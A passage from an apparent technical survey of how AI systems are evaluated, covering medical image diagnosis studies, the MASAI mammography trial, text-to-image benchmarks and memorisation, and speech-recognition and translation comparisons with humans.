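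A simple classifier that read the output of the image half could still recover the right number of stones on boards with up to 120. The model could also judge, with better than 70% accuracy, whether a board with 50 to 99 stones matched a text with the same number of characters. It had the information about quantity but had not learned to turn it into a number word for quantities missing from its training pictures. Pang and colleagues report the same weakness in Qwen3-VL, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on small boards with up to 20 stones. The other open models they tried could not count reliably even below ten. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well count better.

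## Reading medical scans

The convolutional networks from the ImageNet competition needed little change to work on medical images. Researchers replaced the 1,000 categories with a diagnosis and fine-tuned the pretrained weights on scans that doctors had labelled. By 2016, one such network nearly matched specialists' diagnoses in a laboratory test. The best evidence of how these systems perform in routine care came ten years later, from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

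### A laboratory score for eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Screening programmes photograph the retina and send patients with moderate or worse disease to a specialist. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google system trained for this task on 128,175 photographs, each graded by three to seven doctors. The team tested it on two other collections, using the majority vote of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer.

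The system gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and its users choose a threshold above which a patient needs a referral. Two numbers describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. With a strict threshold, the larger test collection gave these counts:

| | Specialists saw disease | Specialists saw none |
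|---|---|---|
| System flagged | 617 | 150 |
| System cleared | 66 | 7,955 |

Sensitivity was 617/(617 + 66) = 90.3%, and specificity was 7,955/(7,955 + 150) = 98.1%. A lower threshold raised sensitivity to 97.5% and cut specificity to 93.4%. In this collection, that meant about 17 missed cases instead of 66 and about 535 false alarms instead of 150.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a plot of sensitivity against 1 − specificity, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Suppose two diseased cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Google system reached 0.991 on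 one collection and 0.990 on the other.

Google's system was a large advance on older software. On the smaller collection, it had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 96.8% and 59.4% for an earlier system, though the two studies defined the correct diagnosis differently. The correct diagnosis was itself uncertain, since all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only about a fifth of the photographs that the majority judged to show disease.

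The headline figures also exclude 1,158 photographs from the larger collection that were not clear enough to grade fully. When Gulshan and colleagues included them and treated an unclear photograph as a reason for referral, specificity at the lower threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

### The same task in Thai clinics

Unclear photographs caused much of the trouble when Google took its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy to Thailand. The country had good reason to try software. It had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, and a result could take ten weeks, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that, on 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity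 of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for human graders.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and the rules required those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking photographs they believed showed no disease. Slow connections also delayed uploads to a remote server, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

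Nurses could also identify a positive result at once, which sped up referrals. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the procedure during the study to have specialists review each unclear image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

In a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study did not test the system without their review. An American trial, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), came closer by testing a different system, which gave results without a specialist's review, on 900 people with diabetes in primary care. That system had a sensitivity of 87.2%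 and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The Thai nurses could see the system reject photographs, but a neural network can also fail in a way that nobody in the clinic would notice. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a health care network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept each patient's images within one part of the data. All the results are AUCs.

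| Training images | New images from the same source or sources | Images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, higher than the networks trained on one hospital. Scored on each hospital separately, it reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images, about the same as those networks. Pooling the data had hardly improved its ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital. The higher combined score came from comparing pairs of sick and healthy patients from different hospitals.

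Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unwell to go to the radiology department, and the team's labelling software counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Because the rates differed so much, the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

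Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861, because roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH. Given a random pneumonia image and a random image without pneumonia, the rule orders them correctly about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. That gives 0.73 + 0.125, or about 0.86.

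The 0.931 score is therefore a misleading baseline for the fall to 0.815 in Indiana. The network scored no better than 0.815 within either of its training hospitals. The Indiana score is also uncertain. The images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

A network can easily use the hospital as a shortcut, because an X-ray contains clues to where it was taken. The team trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

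Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible by varying it. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
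| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal across the training hospitals, the network did equally well on their patients and on outside patients in Indiana. As the difference in prevalence grew, it scored better on the training hospitals' patients but no better, and perhaps worse, in Indiana. The Indiana intervals are too wide to be sure of a decline there, but the gap between the last two columns is significant in every group with unequal prevalence.

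Training and using a network at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### COVID-19 models

In 2020 many groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with near-perfect scores. Their data had an extreme form of the pneumonia problem, since all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a typical dataset by combining 408 positive images from journal figures and websites with negative images from the NIH collection. Their networks did very well on held-out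 images from the same sources but lost half of that performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to see which features affected the predictions. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image and lowered them for the positive one. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients stood or lay differently in the two collections.

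In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such clues by cropping each image to the lungs. Their network had an AUC of 1.00 on sources it had trained on and 0.38 on new ones, which is worse than guessing. When the images with and without COVID-19 both came from the Valencia region, the figures were 0.96 and 0.63. They also note that several published models had compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five, so a model could separate the groups by rib cage size alone.

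Testing at an outside hospital does not reveal every shortcut a network has learned. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in the same way at both places, a network can use it and still do well on the outside test.

In 2021, a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it examined was fit for clinical use. Better data helped only partly. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from hospitals across Britain. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from a Spanish hospital. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases.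 Shortcuts don't explain all of these failures, because an infection that has not reached the lungs doesn't show on an X-ray.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

Most of the studies so far scored a network against labels, but the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured what happened to women when radiologists used one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

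Random assignment removes the fault that misled the pneumonia network, since the two groups differ only by chance in age, health and equipment. The trial's outcome, interval cancer, was also harder to fake than agreement with a label. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez summarises.

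| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection was 29% higher with AI (95% interval 9% to 51%), and the reading workload was 44% lower. If workload means the number of readings, this reduction implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had one human reader instead of two.

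The main question was whether dropping so many second readings would miss more cancers. The trial tested for non-inferiority, with a margin fixed beforehand: AI-supported reading should not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading met the criterion. The data make it unlikely that it adds more than about 0.3 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

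Passing the non-inferiority test does not show that AI reduces interval cancers or that the two methods are equal. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, against 93 in the other group, and the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but the trial reports those counts only as descriptive results. A reader who thinks a 20% margin is too generous can reasonably want more evidence.

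The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but its benefit to women depends on what the extra cancers were. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the remaining 1.2 must be cancers that the next screening round would have found, so those women were treated sooner. Others may be slow growths that would never have caused harm, and doctors call finding these overdiagnosis. Such growths raise sensitivity as much as dangerous cancers do.

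MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes, though the rise in sensitivity for invasive cancers is somewhat reassuring. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. This German study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. About 0.6 of the extra one per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment instead of random assignment.

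### The radiologist's part

In both countries radiologists still read the scans. The German software tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. When a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, the software raised an alert, and the alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

This arrangement works only if radiologists keep their own judgement when the software is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had planted errors in 12 of 40 cases, far more than real systems make, so the size of the effect in practice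 is unknown. In a smaller study of cancers that an AI system had missed, ten British readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the system.

Commercial software also changes after a trial has tested it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of one commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For the 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

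## Making images from a description

An image generator turns a description into a picture. Thousands of different pictures fit "a dog on a beach", so researchers can't score a generator against a single correct picture. They have instead used statistics over large sets of images, human raters and, more recently, automatic checks that a picture contains what the description asked for. In 2022, generators made very realistic pictures but still failed at simple requests, such as a red cube on top of a blue one.

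### Adversarial networks

The first networks to make convincing images at scale were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the method as a game between two players. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator looks at an image, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. In the simplest version, which Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats as a zero-sum game, training adjusts the discriminator to raise the quantity

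V = average of ln D(real image) + average of ln(1 − D(generated image))

and adjusts the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real photographs 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its images get 0.6, V falls to ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 = −1.02.

Two networks that train against each other can keep adjusting to each other without converging. The generator can also end up producing only a few images that fool the discriminator, a fault known as mode collapse.

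### Diffusion

Diffusion models train a single network on a fixed task, removing noise from pictures, instead of setting two networks against each other as GANs do. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed that this could produce high-quality images, sometimes better than those of other methods. Diffusion had largely displaced GANs within about two years, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023).

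Training starts by adding noise to a photograph. The program picks a random step t and computes

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

where the noise is a random number for each pixel and a depends on t. A fixed schedule lowers a from 1, which leaves the picture untouched, to 0, which leaves only noise. Take a pixel with the value 0.8, a step where a = 0.64, and a noise value of −0.5. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34.

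The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting −0.4 for this pixel, where the true noise is −0.5, gives a loss of (−0.5 + 0.4)² = 0.01. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, because the formula can be solved for the original pixel. Here that gives (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.725, close to the true 0.8.

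To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the picture, and the program removes part of it and usually adds back a little fresh noise. Removing all the noise at once would give a blurry picture, because the best single guess from pure noise is an average of all the training pictures. With small steps, the rough layout appears early and the details later. Different starting noise gives a different picture. The same procedure also helps predict the shapes of proteins.

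The text steers every step. A language network turns the description into vectors, and the image network draws on them through attention. Most systems then exaggerate the effect of the text with a method called classifier-free guidance:

guided noise = w × (prediction with the text) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it)

One network can make both predictions if developers blank out the caption for, say, 10% of the training examples. If it predicts 0.5 with the text and 0.3 without it, a weight of w = 3 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, well above the 0.5 predicted with the text. A larger w makes pictures match the description better, but also less varied and eventually garish.

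### Three systems of 2022

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 works in two stages, as Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. It builds on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and represents each image as a vector. In the first stage, another network uses the caption to predict the CLIP vector of a fitting image. In the second, a diffusion model turns that vector into an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

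Google's Imagen uses a similar chain of diffusion models but takes its text vectors from a large language model trained only on text. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that enlarging this language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image model did.

Stable Diffusion follows the method of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues. One network compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion takes place in that grid, and another network expands the result into a full picture. This method needs considerably less computing. Stable Diffusion's weights were public, so outside researchers could examine it much more closely than the other two.

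### Realism scores

The usual measure of realism was the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes a set of real photographs and a set of generated ones through an ImageNet classifier and compares the statistics of the features that the classifier computes:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature, the formula reduces to (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)². If real photographs average 2 with a spread of 1, and generated ones average 2.5 with a spread of 0.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A generator that always made the same picture, with the same average of 2.5, would have no spread and score 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so a lack of variety worsens the FID score.

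On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, OpenAI's earlier diffusion model GLIDE had an FID score of 12.24, DALL·E 2 had 10.39 and Imagen had 7.27, where lower is better. Small differences in FID are unreliable, since the DALL·E 2 paper gives the original 2021 DALL·E a score of about 28 and the Imagen paper gives it 17.89.

Saharia and colleagues also showed people a real photograph beside an Imagen picture for the same caption and asked which looked more real. People chose the Imagen picture 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The figure rose to 43.9% when captions that mention people were left out, so Imagen was worse at people than at other subjects. Raters judged its pictures to fit the captions about as well as the real photographs (91.4 against 91.9 out of 100).

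FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its description, so shuffling the generated pictures among the captions would not change the score. It also differs from human judgement of single pictures. DALL·E 2 had a better FID than GLIDE, but in direct comparisons raters chose its pictures as more realistic 48.9% of the time and as the better match for the caption 45.3% of the time. They preferred DALL·E 2 for variety 70.5% of the time.

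COCO captions are also too easy to separate good systems. Two versions of Imagen with different text networks performed about equally on COCO, but raters preferred one of them in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of 200 harder descriptions that the Google team wrote. Imagen also beat DALL·E 2 on DrawBench, though Google ran the comparison.

Ramesh and colleagues reported that DALL·E 2 often swapped the colours of two cubes, produced garbled lettering when asked for a sign reading "deep learning", and drew busy scenes such as Times Square with little detail. They suspected that the colour swaps happened because a CLIP vector records which colours and objects a picture contains, but not reliably which colour belongs to which object.

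### Testing the match with the description

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark that tests for such faults. It has 553 short descriptions in six groups, all from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", and each system makes four pictures per description. An object detector finds the objects and draws a box around each. The program counts the boxes, compares their positions and, where colour matters, cuts out each object and uses CLIP to identify its colour. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the description.

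| Task | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Two objects | 38% | 51% | 74% | 74% |
| Counting, 2 to 4 objects | 35% | 44% | 39% | 66% |
| Colour of one object | 76% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Relative position | 4% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| Two objects, two colours | 6% | 17% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 43% | 50% | 55% | 61% |

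IF-XL, from the group DeepFloyd, was the best model tested, but it tended to put the first object in the description on the left, whatever position the description asked for. Larger versions of IF were better at drawing two objects together, counting, and giving two objects the different colours described, but no better at positions. The automatic judge agreed with human raters on 83% of pictures, close to the 88% agreement between raters.

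As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues also searched a huge web collection for the real picture that best fitted each description. These pictures scored 35% overall and 0% on prompts that gave each of two objects its own colour, because photographs of unusual combinations, such as a blue cow, are rare. A generator that passes such prompts must be combining things it learned separately.

### The systems of 2025 and 2026

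GenEval scores rose quickly, but the benchmark's automatic scoring then became unreliable. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the automatic scores with people's judgments of pictures from eight systems, one picture per description.

| System | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 53.5% | 56.6% |
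| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large (2024) | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The detector was trained on COCO, whose dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, so it could miss a correct table that looked different. The human score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached 96.7% when another model first added detail to the descriptions. The newest automatic scores are about as high. *RAISE* (2026), a method that checks pictures and revises them, reached 94% and got every two-object prompt right. *EPIC* (2026), a similar method, reached 90%. The *EPIC* paper also used GPT-5.5 to re-examine the pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and the verdicts differed for some pictures in every category. The check covered only those pictures, so it could not find errors that GenEval had missed.

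Image generators have mostly stopped leaving out objects, giving single objects the wrong colour and miscounting two to four things. These errors return when a description combines several demands. Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 new prompts with three to ten elements each, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". The best system got 85.3% of the individual elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

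Some of that gap arises because a prompt fails if any element is wrong. A system that gets each element right 85% of the time, independently, would satisfy 0.85⁴ = 52% of four-element prompts and 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of ten-element ones. Actual scores on the longest prompts were close to zero, lower than independent errors would produce. Most errors involved counts, positions and actions such as chasing. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative position 60% of the time.

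The hardest current test, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), has 801 prompts, chosen for their difficulty, in nine areas. One describes 23 dice that add up to 131, and another describes a compass needle that points at the setting sun. The scores below are the percentage of tasks in which a picture met every requirement.

| Area | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code |
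|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in the picture | 41.5 | 30.4 | 65.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 40.8 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 26.7 |
| Unstated calculation | 38.1 | 6.5 | 58.4 |
| All nine areas | 23.9 | 14.9 | 40.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which nearly solved GenEval, scored 5.5 here. These scores come from deliberately extreme requests, so they don't show how often the systems fail on ordinary ones. Nano Banana Pro does best on writing, where the tasks are far harder than a two-word sign. One asks for twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation".

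Much of the remaining weakness is in working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, the overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, and the score on unstated calculations rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The score on space and perspective fell from 18.4 to 12.5. GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that draws the picture, though its images scored lower for looks.

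### Copies of training pictures

A generator that only copied its training pictures would also produce realistic images. Nasr and colleagues checked for such copying in the output of Stable Diffusion, which had trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected the model had memorised an image and compared those pictures with the training set.

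A strict measure of pixel distance confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the captions most likely to produce a copy. Most of the copied pictures were photographs of recognisable people, and more than a third carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use. The count covers only near-identical reproductions, not imitations of an artist's style or new pictures of a real person.

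Imagen copied training images more often than Stable Diffusion did. The same procedure on Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated captions found 23 copies, and the model also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures. Saharia and colleagues had reported that overfitting was not a problem for Imagen, which shows that developers can learn little about single images from an average score.

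In experiments with small models, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. Models with better FID scores also leaked more. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a test for whether a picture had been in the training data detected 7% of the training pictures for the model with the worst FID and nearly all of them for the model with the best.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), but does not end it. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, IF and Midjourney v4, including systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Some were "template" copies, which keep most of a training picture but change part of it, so a simple pixel comparison can miss them.

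*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that these earlier searches relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training set. Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat them on a commercial system with secret training images.

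## Transcribing speech and translating text

Speech and translation are easier to score than pictures, because a judge can compare a transcript with the recording and a translation with the original text. In 2016 Microsoft claimed that its system matched humans at transcribing telephone conversations, and in 2018 it made the same claim for translating Chinese news articles. In each case other researchers soon repeated the comparison, took more care with the human side, and found that the machine did worse than people.

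### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A program lines up the system's transcript with a careful reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. Suppose someone says "she was in the back of the car" and the system writes "she is in back of the old car". It has substituted "is" for "was", deleted a "the" and inserted "old". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%. Every word counts equally, so losing an "a" counts as much as losing a "not". A transcript with enough extra words can have an error rate above 100%.

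### Telephone conversations

Microsoft's test used recorded telephone calls from an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2000. The calls come in two parts: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat freely. Each part has 40 speakers and about 21,500 words.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) describe a system that combined several neural networks. The networks turned sound into candidate transcripts, and language models re-ranked these by how plausible their wording was. Re-ranking lowered one network's error rate on Switchboard from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining the networks lowered the rate to 5.8%.

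To measure human accuracy, the Microsoft team used a commercial firm that already transcribed recordings for the company every week. One week the team included the test calls without comment. As usual, one person typed each call and a second corrected it. The machine's error rate on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points lower than the transcribers', a difference of about 21 words.

IBM researchers doubted the reported human error rate and measured it themselves. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three people independently transcribed the calls, listening to each recording three or four times, and a senior transcriber then checked their work.

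| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's worst transcriber, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |

*Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers knew they were taking part in an experiment. IBM's human figure also comes from the best of its three transcribers, which slightly overstates human accuracy. This affects the comparison on Switchboard, where IBM's system falls within the range of the three transcribers, but not on CallHome, where even the worst of them was well ahead of both machines. Much of the difference between Microsoft's and IBM's human figures came from skipped words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber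 left it out 20 times.

Microsoft's figure describes ordinary commercial transcription, which is what a company would replace, while IBM's is closer to what people can do when they transcribe carefully. In a follow-up paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), Microsoft accepted that the human error rate is not fixed.

Switchboard also has a leakage problem, because 36 of its 40 test speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues note that their networks are very good at memorising speech patterns. The training calls were mostly between strangers, so the systems had little training on the kind of conversation found in CallHome.

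### Other speakers

A good score on Switchboard doesn't show that a system works well for voices that are rare in its training data. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so grammar and vocabulary can't fully explain it. The researchers attributed the gap to the part of the systems that turns sound into words, and suspected that it had been trained on too little Black speech.

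Companies have since replaced those systems, and the gap may well be smaller now. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

### Passages nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, after training it on about 680,000 hours of audio from the web. One half of the network turns the sound into vectors, and the other half uses those vectors and the text it has already written to predict the next piece of the transcript. The second half therefore works much like a language model, and when the recording goes quiet, it can add a likely sentence that nobody said.

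In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as references to violence. They were more likely in recordings with long pauses. Word error rate is barely affected by such inventions, since ten invented words in a thousand add one percentage point, the same as ten misheard articles. Readers can spot a misheard article, but they have no reason to doubt a fluent invented sentence.

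Newer evidence comes indirectly from the yearly contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025 its organisers transcribed video clips with a later version of Whisper, and switched to an older version when the newer one invented text or left out punctuation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clips were the hardest material in the contest and gives recognition errors as the likely reason.

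*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published human ratings for the 2026 contest, which run from 0 to 100. Human translators scored 83.4 on spoken documents and 83.8 on the rest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots and 88.6 on plain text. The two comparisons cover different documents, so they give only a rough idea of how much worse machines still translate when the source isn't clean text.

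### From phrase tables to neural networks

Until about 2016, the big translation services relied on phrase tables. To build one, a program counted how often each short phrase corresponded to another across millions of sentences paired with their translations. If 900 of 1,000 occurrences of a German phrase had the same English counterpart, the table gave that pair a probability of 0.9. To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into known phrases, tried different translations and word orders, and kept the combination that scored best on the table and on a separate model of fluent English.

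Translating phrase by phrase works badly when distant words belong together. In German, "sagte" means "said", but "sagte … ab" means "cancelled", and a dozen words can stand in between. An encoder-decoder network handles such cases better because one half processes the source sentence and the other can draw on all of it while writing the translation. The original transformer had this design, as did the system Google put into service in 2016, a recurrent network with attention.

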